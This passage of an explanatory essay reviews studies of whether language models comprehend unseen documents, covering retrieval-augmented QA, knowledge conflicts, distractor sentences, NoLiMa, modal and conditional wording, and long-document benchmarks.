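Pandey also compressed the four models to 4 bits per weight. To check whether this mattered, Pandey ran Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on 200 questions from Natural Questions. It scored 24.0% without passages and 16.5 to 17.5% with passages from the search programs, which usually failed to find the answer. Poor passages can therefore hurt an uncompressed model too. But the check included no oracle passages, so it didn't test whether an uncompressed model would read good passages better than the compressed ones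 did.

### Near-equal scores from 1.5B to 72B

Two of these models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, did far better in another study. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) compared them with Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) The study measured the probability each model assigned to the reference answer before and after it received a passage.

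For a reference answer of k tokens, the uncertainty without a passage is

U_before = −(1/k) × Σ log P(token, given the question and the answer's earlier tokens).

U_after is the same quantity with the passage added to the input. Normalized Context Utilization (NCU) is the share of the original uncertainty that the passage removed:

NCU = (U_before − U_after) / (U_before + ε).

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Results below 0 are set to 0, and those above 1 are set to 1. The formula resembles the earlier correction r, but uses uncertainty in place of wrong answers. If a passage raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.01 to 0.90, the uncertainty falls from 4.61 to 0.11 and NCU is 0.98.

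The average NCU was 0.864 at both 1.5B and 7B parameters, and 0.868 at 72B. By this measure, the largest model got almost exactly as much from the passage as the smallest, which has 1/48 as many parameters. GPT-4o-mini, whose size is not public, averaged 0.777.

However, models with equal NCU may not read equally well. If a passage raises the probability of an answer from 0.001 to 0.10, NCU is 0.67, although the model would still usually give a different answer. The measure also heavily penalises small drops in probability when a model is already confident. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the model will almost certainly still answer correctly, but the formula gives −9.5, which the limits raise to 0. Without the limits, GPT-4o-mini's average was −7,779, which Or attributes to near-zero values of U_before. Its lower NCU may therefore partly reflect how much it had already memorised.

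The study also reports accuracies, counting a model as accurate on a question if the geometric mean of the reference answer's token probabilities is above 0.05. A model can pass this threshold even when it is unlikely to produce the answer. For example, if the three tokens of a name have probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9, their geometric mean is 0.09, which passes, but the model would produce the name only about once in 1,200 attempts. This lenient threshold may explain why the 1.5B model was "accurate" on 53.6% of the questions without a passage. In Pandey's study, which drew on two of the same three datasets, it got 9.0% by exact match.

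The next table compares results, in percent, for the same two Qwen models when given a passage that was supposed to contain the answer. Pandey's figures combine the known and unknown questions because the other tests didn't separate them.

| Test | What counted as correct | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKBench, open-ended | Reply matching the article's wording | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Or | Average token probability above 0.05 | 95.9 | 92.3 |
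| Pandey | Exact match | 13.0 | 22.7 |

The lenient threshold helps to explain the scores above 90%, but strict marking can't explain Pandey's low scores, because OKBench was also strict. These models can find a short answer in a text, so that isn't the problem either. The remaining differences are the passages, the compression of the models and the questions. The 7B model did slightly better on unknown HotpotQA questions than on unknown Natural Questions (16.9% against 12.5%), even though HotpotQA questions often need two facts, which one short passage may not supply. The choice of passages seems the most likely cause. Checking 756 passages for sufficient context and rerunning the models at 16 bits would settle the matter with fairly little effort.

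### When the answer is a list

The scores are also nearly equal because the reading was easy. The NCU study allowed five tokens per answer and no written reasoning, and each news question required only a few words from one story. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) sets a harder task, with 9,045 questions based on Wikipedia tables, each answered by a list of 3 to 10 items. Simple questions require only the items, while complex ones also require details of each. For example, one complex question requires a list of the awards that nominated *John Wick: Chapter 4* for its stunts in 2023 and 2024, with the recipient and result for each.

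They ran some models with and without the source page. The score is an F1 over list items, and a language model judges whether each item matches its counterpart in the reference list. The table adds a rough value for the correction r.

| Model | No page, all | With page, all | With page, simple | With page, complex | r, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 | 43.7 | 28.7 | 0.35 |
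| Ministral 3 8B | 4.8 | 47.7 | 52.2 | 41.1 | 0.45 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 15.8 | 63.5 | 67.8 | 57.3 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 0.77 |

Size matters well beyond 4B here. The corrected score rises from 0.35 to 0.57 across the first three models, which all come from Mistral and received the same maximum amount of text. The penalty for complex questions also shrinks, from 15 points for the 3B model to about 3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that small models have trouble combining facts even when every fact is on the page.

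Part of the penalty on complex questions may come from layout instead. The scoring program splits each reply into list items, and without the page, Ministral 3B produced the required nested layout only 2.1% of the time. It got the layout of simple lists right far more often (76.3%), but with the page, it still scored 24 points below Magistral on those lists, so layout can't explain the whole effect of size. The small models may also have struggled to find the right table, since the test allowed them up to 400,000 characters of the page.

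Claude Opus 4.6 scores 4 points higher than Gemma 4 31B with the page, but their corrected scores are the same. By this estimate, Claude's lead comes from what it could already recall. The questions are only moderately suited to this comparison, because a familiar Wikipedia page may also prompt recall.

### Small models trained to use documents

Size and training usually change together, so it is easy to credit one with the effects of the other. In *OCC-RAG*, Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) kept the size fixed. They further trained the 0.6B and 1.7B base versions of Qwen3 on about 3.25 million artificial examples of answering from supplied passages. Most were simple lookups, but about 427,000 required several facts, and 43,000 had no answer in the passages.

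One larger model wrote the questions for this training material, and another wrote out the reasoning for each answer by analysing the question, quoting the relevant passages and combining them. Before answering, the small model had to state whether the question was answerable. The training examples also included similar but unhelpful passages, so the model had to learn to pick out the useful ones.

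The table compares the results with ordinary Qwen3 models, which also wrote out their reasoning before answering. MuSiQue, like HotpotQA, requires facts from several passages. ConFiQA supplies false statements that the model should follow. The last column gives the share of unanswerable MuSiQue questions that the model declined to answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | ConFiQA | Abstention |
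|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.8 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 70.0 |
| OCC-RAG-0.6B | 57.6 | 36.6 | 79.9 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 | 30.7 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| OCC-RAG-1.7B | 60.9 | 38.2 | 81.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 43.9 | 77.6 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.4 | 49.3 | 75.8 | 87.0 |

On ConFiQA, the trained 0.6B model beat the 32B model, which has over 50 times as many weights. The trained model also scored more than twice as high as the ordinary 0.6B model on MuSiQue. Low scores for small models in other studies therefore don't prove that size is what limits them. Whether a small model follows the document and abstains when it should seems to depend heavily on training.

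The larger models kept their lead where several facts had to be combined. Qwen3-8B beat both trained models on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and at 1.7B the trained model did no better on HotpotQA than an ordinary model that reasoned first. The trained models also had an advantage on MuSiQue, because Savkin and colleagues built their multi-fact training examples from passages in MuSiQue's own training set. The models had therefore practised on the same kind of material, though not on the test questions.

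Monteiro and colleagues found a smaller result in the same direction with their invented articles, when they tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained further for question answering. Its recall was 57.2% on the articles, compared with 54.8% for the ordinary version, but 63.5% on TriviaQA, compared with 71.0%. (These figures are from their table. Their text describes the changes the other way round.) The prompts also differed, so the extra training may not explain the whole change.

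### Do larger models rely more on memory?

The studies also disagree about knowledge conflicts. In the NCU study, a program replaced the answer in each passage with an invented one. The original answer still passed the 0.05 threshold in 34.9% of cases for the 1.5B model, 33.1% for the 7B model, 42.5% for the 72B model and 47.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Or takes this as evidence that larger models, and perhaps commercial ones especially, override the document more often.

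Larger models also have memorised more of the original answers. Without a passage, the same four models passed the threshold on 53.6%, 51.9%, 55.9% and 62.0% of the questions. Dividing the conflict rates by these figures gives 0.65, 0.64, 0.76 and 0.76. This rough adjustment removes the difference between GPT-4o-mini and the 72B model, which was the sign that commercial training made the model more resistant to the passage. The two smaller Qwen models still differ from the 72B one. But passing the threshold doesn't mean that the model would have given the original answer, since the invented one could still have been more likely.

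Savkin and colleagues examined the answers models gave to questions about ConFiQA's false passages. Gemma 3's memorisation ratio was 7.7% at 1B, 8.9% at 4B, 7.6% at 12B and 8.0% at 27B. For Qwen3 models that reasoned first, it stayed between 6.9% and 8.5% from 0.6B to 32B, with no steady rise. In one of their examples, the text names Charles de Gaulle as the first president of the United States. Llama 3.3 70B followed the text and answered de Gaulle, while an 8B Llama model answered George Washington.

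Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that the memorisation ratio rose with model size, but their models had been trained on passages chosen by a search program. Differences in training and scoring could explain why the later results vary, though none of these studies tested that directly. Scoring the same models on the same altered passages with both the threshold and the memorisation ratio would at least show how much the results depend on the scoring method.

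## Does a high score on unseen documents show comprehension?

A program can score well on invented documents without understanding much of them. The Greenfield question gives a date that also appears in the sentence reporting the attack, so a program could find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and copy out the event. The no-document control wouldn't catch this, because the program can't answer without the article. Richardson and colleagues' word-matching program worked in much the same way and got 58% on invented children's stories.

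### Misleading sentences

In 2017, Jia and Liang tested how far the reading programs of the time depended on such matches. To each SQuAD passage they added a sentence that resembled the question but was about something else. One question asks which quarterback played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the passage says it was John Elway. The added sentence is about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A program that had correctly answered Elway switched to Dean. Across 16 published programs, the average F1 fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores also fell, but much less.

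The added sentences didn't contradict the passages, so a reader who understood both had no reason to change the answer. The programs evidently got much of their 75% score by matching similar words.

Similar text also lowered the scores of later language models. Hutter, Rau and colleagues, in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, gave models five passages, one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. When the other four were on the same subject but lacked the answer, Llama 2's score fell by about 12% as the useful passage moved from first place to last. When the other four were random, it fell by about 1%. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that passages picked by a search program lower scores more than the same number of random ones, even when the passage with the answer is always present. Retrieval-augmented generation routinely creates these conditions because it searches for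 passages that resemble the question.

### Questions that share no words with the text

Another approach is to remove the overlap, so that matching words can't help. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) hides a single sentence in a long text and asks questions that share almost no words with it. For example, the sentence might mention that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question might ask which character cannot eat brandade. To answer, the model has to know that brandade contains fish and that vegans don't eat fish.

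NoLiMa tested 13 models, all advertised as supporting at least 128,000 tokens, on questions that share few words with the sentence needed to answer them. The models did well on texts under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. GPT-4o's success on short texts shows that it had the background knowledge, so its trouble was in finding or using the sentence among a lot of other text. Restoring some shared words made the task much easier, and adding an irrelevant sentence with a word from the question made it harder. The later GPT-4.1 did better, but its score still fell as the text got longer.

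The effect is still large in small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares NoLiMa with QA-1, a more conventional task that hides SQuAD passages among other passages. The table gives percentage accuracy by length in tokens.

| Model | Task | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
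| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

Qwen3-4B lost 12% of its QA-1 score and 87% of its NoLiMa score between the shortest and longest texts. The low NoLiMa scores at 4,000 tokens may be partly due to missing knowledge, since a 4B model may not know what brandade is. QA-1 uses SQuAD, which is old and famous, so recall probably raises its scores. But neither missing knowledge nor recall explains why the NoLiMa score falls so much faster as the text gets longer. Part of the problem seems to be finding the relevant sentence. The same work tests a method that uses the question to adjust how the model encodes word positions. The method adds no new facts, yet it raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%.

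Larger recent models do much better, though not all of them. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on texts of up to a million characters and required them to cite the lines that supported each answer. In one test, two invented facts were scattered among thousands of unrelated ones. For example, one line might say "Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai" and another might mention the company's new smart wearable, FitBand. The model then had to say which wearable came from a Mumbai company, a question that shares words with both lines. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93 to 100% correctly up to 700,000 characters.

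Their version of NoLiMa separated the models more clearly. They added the fact that brandade is made with fish, so the text contained both facts needed for the answer. Gemini 3 Flash cited the sentence about the vegan character 99.5% of the time and GPT-5 95.1%, but Sonnet 4.5 only 64.6%. Sonnet's near-perfect score on the invented facts would have been a poor predictor of its performance when the question and the text use different words.

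### "Might have" and "would have"

A matching sentence can also contain a word that changes what follows from it. For their second set of experiments, Basmov and colleagues rewrote the 50 sentences about imaginary people and things so that they no longer answered the questions. For example, the correct answer to "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" became "None". The researchers published the scores as bar charts, and the table summarises what they report.

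| Construction | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. | Slightly worse than on plain statements for most models, with Mixtral weaker |
| Expression of doubt | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | GPT-3.5 did well, GPT-4 less so, and LLaMA 2 and Mixtral fell sharply |
| Modal verb | The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. | Very large drop for every model, and among the hardest constructions |
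| "If" clause | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, their society might have become fairer. | Very large drop for every model |
| "Would" clause | If their society had been more progressive, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. | Very large drop for every model |

The same models had been almost perfect on the plain statement. Basmov and colleagues checked ChatGPT's errors by hand and found that in about 95% of them the model had answered "women's rights" as if the "might" or "if" weren't there. It had found the right sentence and the right phrase, which is all that many reading tests require.

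The modal sentences are a slightly unfair test. If the text says the Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights, a helpful person could answer "possibly women's rights", but the instructions allowed only a phrase from the text or "None". The conditionals don't have this problem, because nobody should conclude from "they would have fought" that they did.

Basmov and colleagues then made the same changes to sentences about real people and things. The models were worse at abstaining when the original sentence was true, as in "Mary Wollstonecraft might have fought for women's rights", and most were better at it when the original was false. They improved because contradictions with remembered facts made them abstain more in general, which happened to be correct here, and not because they read the false sentences more carefully. LLaMA 2 didn't improve because it more often gave the remembered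 answer. A model can therefore answer correctly about a real subject because the sentence contradicts what it remembers, even if it ignores the "might".

Basmov and colleagues told the models to ignore their own knowledge, and in some runs then asked whether the text contained evidence for the answer. These prompts raised scores, but modal and conditional sentences remained harder than plain and negated ones.

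No one seems to have published a repeat of these experiments on current models, which may well do far better. Later work extends the idea to questions that rest on a false assumption. In one example from *RefusalBench* (2025), the text states that John has never attended meetings, and the question is why he stopped attending. Any answer that gives a reason would be wrong, however well its words match the text.

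### Knowing the subject

A document can be new to a reader who already knows a lot about its subject. For a study published in 1988, Recht and Leslie chose 64 junior high school students who were either good or poor readers and who knew either a lot or a little about baseball. Each student read an account of half an inning, then re-enacted it with figures on a model field, retold it, summarised it and sorted its sentences by importance. Students who knew a lot about baseball did better on every measure, and the advantage was large enough to make up for poor readers' generally weak reading.

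None of the students could have known the events of that half-inning beforehand. Knowing the game let them work out why a runner moved and which plays mattered, and it probably also made the account easier to remember. The study measured recall after reading, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain if the students could look back at the text.

Language models probably get similar help from background knowledge, which the no-document control can't detect. Knowledge of baseball doesn't reveal who scored in an invented game, so it raises the open-book score but leaves the closed-book score near zero. Gu and colleagues compared answers that did and didn't appear in training, but their comparison concerns knowledge of the particular answer, not of the subject. Larger models have more background knowledge on most subjects, so some of their advantage on unseen documents may come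 from that knowledge rather than from greater skill with text.

Whether prior knowledge of the subject spoils a test depends on what the test is for. A law firm that wants a model to read new contracts has no reason to exclude knowledge of contract law, since the model will also have that knowledge when it reads the firm's contracts. A researcher comparing how well two models read in general has a problem if all the texts are about subjects that one model knows better. On the baseball passage alone, Recht and Leslie's poor readers who knew the game could look like good readers. School tests usually include passages on many subjects, which reduces the advantage of knowing any one of them but doesn't remove it.

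Trying to remove background knowledge altogether would make little sense. Even the Eurythmics question requires a little, and a reader with none couldn't follow a newspaper. I would count general knowledge of a subject as part of reading and exclude only knowledge that answers the particular question.

A test can still measure how much a model depends on familiar ideas by defining new ones in the text. For example, an experimenter could write the same report twice, once about baseball and once about an invented sport, with its rules explained first. Banerjee and colleagues ran a similar test using false statements about food. In one text, falafel is made with minced lamb, so a vegan character can't eat it. A made-up dish would have avoided the conflict with memorised facts. When the added fact was false instead of true, GLM-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 72% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 28% to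 8%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept high scores.

Background knowledge also makes the citations harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence explaining brandade only 21.4% of the time, far less often than the sentence about the vegan. It may have missed that line, or it may have relied on background knowledge of the dish instead. The model was told to cite every line its answer was based on, so in the second case it was arguably right to leave the line out.

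### Longer and harder documents

Finding a sentence about a vegan that was dropped into an unrelated book isn't much like ordinary reading. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) notes that such a sentence stands out from the text around it and can hold only limited evidence. In its test, people who have read a whole novel write pairs of nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. Several tests from 2026 also use whole documents, and even strong models make many mistakes on them.

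Banerjee and colleagues tested models on 50 questions that each depended on two to four facts from different news articles, and supplied those articles along with 20 others. GPT-5 answered 86% correctly, Sonnet 4.5 answered 82%, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 78%. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gave a correct answer and cited every necessary line only 28% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 only 8%. Some of the missing citations may be harmless, such as when another line in the articles gave the same fact. Still, 37 of the 50 questions were about comparisons or the timing of events. Such questions often have only two plausible answers, so a model that found half the evidence had a good chance of guessing right.

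They also gave each model 11 research papers on language processing and asked questions that identified the relevant paper by an author's surname or a few words of its title. A language model gave each reply full, half or no credit. The table shows average scores in percent. The first five models received 38 answerable and 12 unanswerable questions, and the last three received 150 and 50.

| Model | Answerable | Unanswerable |
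|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.1 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5 | 60.5 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2 | 58.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.5 | 50.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.1 | 50.0 |
| Nemotron-3.5 30B | 52.3 | 53.0 |

The smaller set has only 38 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-5 scored 75.7% on the larger set, 15 points higher than on the smaller one. The scores on unanswerable questions are even less reliable, since 8.3% is one question out of 12, and GPT-5 began four of its 12 replies with "Unanswerable" but got credit for only one. But the open models had 50 such questions each and still failed about half. Ten other papers from the same field contain plenty of plausible answers to a question that the right paper doesn't answer.

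*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from peer review, where experts had read a paper and still had something to ask. Language models turned the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses into questions and answers, and people checked that the final version of each paper contained the information needed to answer the questions. The test set has 2,787 questions about 200 papers from 2024. On the open-ended questions, GPT-5 scored highest, with 68.2 out of 100 for correctness and completeness combined, followed by Gemini 2.5 with 60.8 and Claude 4 with 58.5.

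Chen and colleagues also report that GPT-5's score drops from 68.2 to 37.5 once they take conciseness into account. The lower score is weak evidence about comprehension because it is the first score multiplied by a conciseness rating of 0.549. A perfectly correct and complete set of answers with the same rating would get only 54.9. Even the 68.2 is hard to interpret, because the reference answers are taken from authors' replies to reviewers. They average 88 words, and an expert who stressed different points would lose marks. RPC-Bench tests difficult reading, but not of unseen documents, because the papers and reviews are public and the models may have trained on them.

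Some questions require a reader to go back and reinterpret earlier text. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper reports. The question is how many people Dracula killed on the voyage to England and during his stay there. A ship's log records the crew disappearing one by one and the presence of a tall, thin, pale stranger on board. A newspaper then reports an unidentified corpse tied to the ship's wheel. A reader can tell that Dracula was the stranger and that the corpse was the captain's only by combining these accounts with a later description of Dracula.

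None of the nine existing systems that Theologitis and colleagues tried attributed the ship's deaths to Dracula, although the models had surely been trained on text about such a famous novel. One system read the text in pieces and kept notes, but it had dropped the deaths from its notes by the time it reached the description that explained them. Theologitis and colleagues' own system found all 13 victims. It summarises every document, then summarises each again using the other summaries, and finally arranges the facts in a table or similar structure.

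Most of these systems used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B, so the difference came largely from the software around it. With that model, the new system also beat Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 on CorpusQA, a test whose questions draw on hundreds of documents at once. A low score on scattered evidence may therefore reflect how a system divides up and revisits the text more than how well its model understands each part. This fits with the ListQA results, in which even models that had the whole page often failed to assemble a list from it. Sonnet 5 is the newest model tested in these long-document studies, and stronger models have come out since.

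### What comprehension requires

Whether a high score shows comprehension also depends on what "comprehension" means. Basmov and colleagues define understanding a text practically, as the ability to answer questions correctly from the text. On this view, a system that reliably gives the answers a competent reader would give has understood the text, however the system works internally. It must be reliable across many cases, including questions in unfamiliar words, sentences containing "might", and questions the text doesn't answer. Word matching fails this standard because it works only on some questions.

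In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020), Dunietz and colleagues argue that test makers rarely say what a reader should have understood, and that collecting questions that seem difficult gives an unsystematic sample of a text's content. They propose first defining what a reader should grasp, then writing questions to cover it. For a short story, the reader should grasp where things are, when events happen, what causes them and why the characters act as they do. RPC-Bench takes a similar approach to research papers, with separate question categories for what the authors did, how they did it and why.

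By this standard, five questions about a thousand-word invented article are a small sample. A model could name Greenfield University as the victim without understanding what the article says about how insiders contribute to such attacks. The drawback is that someone has to decide what belongs in the account, and a lawyer and a historian will want different things from the same document. A separate account for each kind of reading seems more realistic than one definition for all of them.

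Banerjee and colleagues require a model to give the right answer and cite the lines that support it. This catches some lucky guesses, but they warn that a citation doesn't guarantee that the model reasoned from the cited text. A word-matching program could also cite the Greenfield sentence correctly, because it answers by finding that sentence.

Some philosophers and linguists think that no set of answers could show comprehension. In 1980, John Searle discussed programs that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese producing perfect answers about a Chinese story by following rules for manipulating the symbols. The person would pass any reading test without understanding a word. A common reply is that the person is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands.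 Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects language to things outside it.

If Searle is right, better reading tests can't show comprehension, because the person in his Chinese room would pass them too. But someone deciding whether to trust a model with a staff handbook needs to know whether its answers will stay right when the wording and the facts change. An experimenter can test that without settling Searle's argument. If the Greenfield article were changed to say only that an attack could have hit the university, a model that understood it would no longer report that one did.
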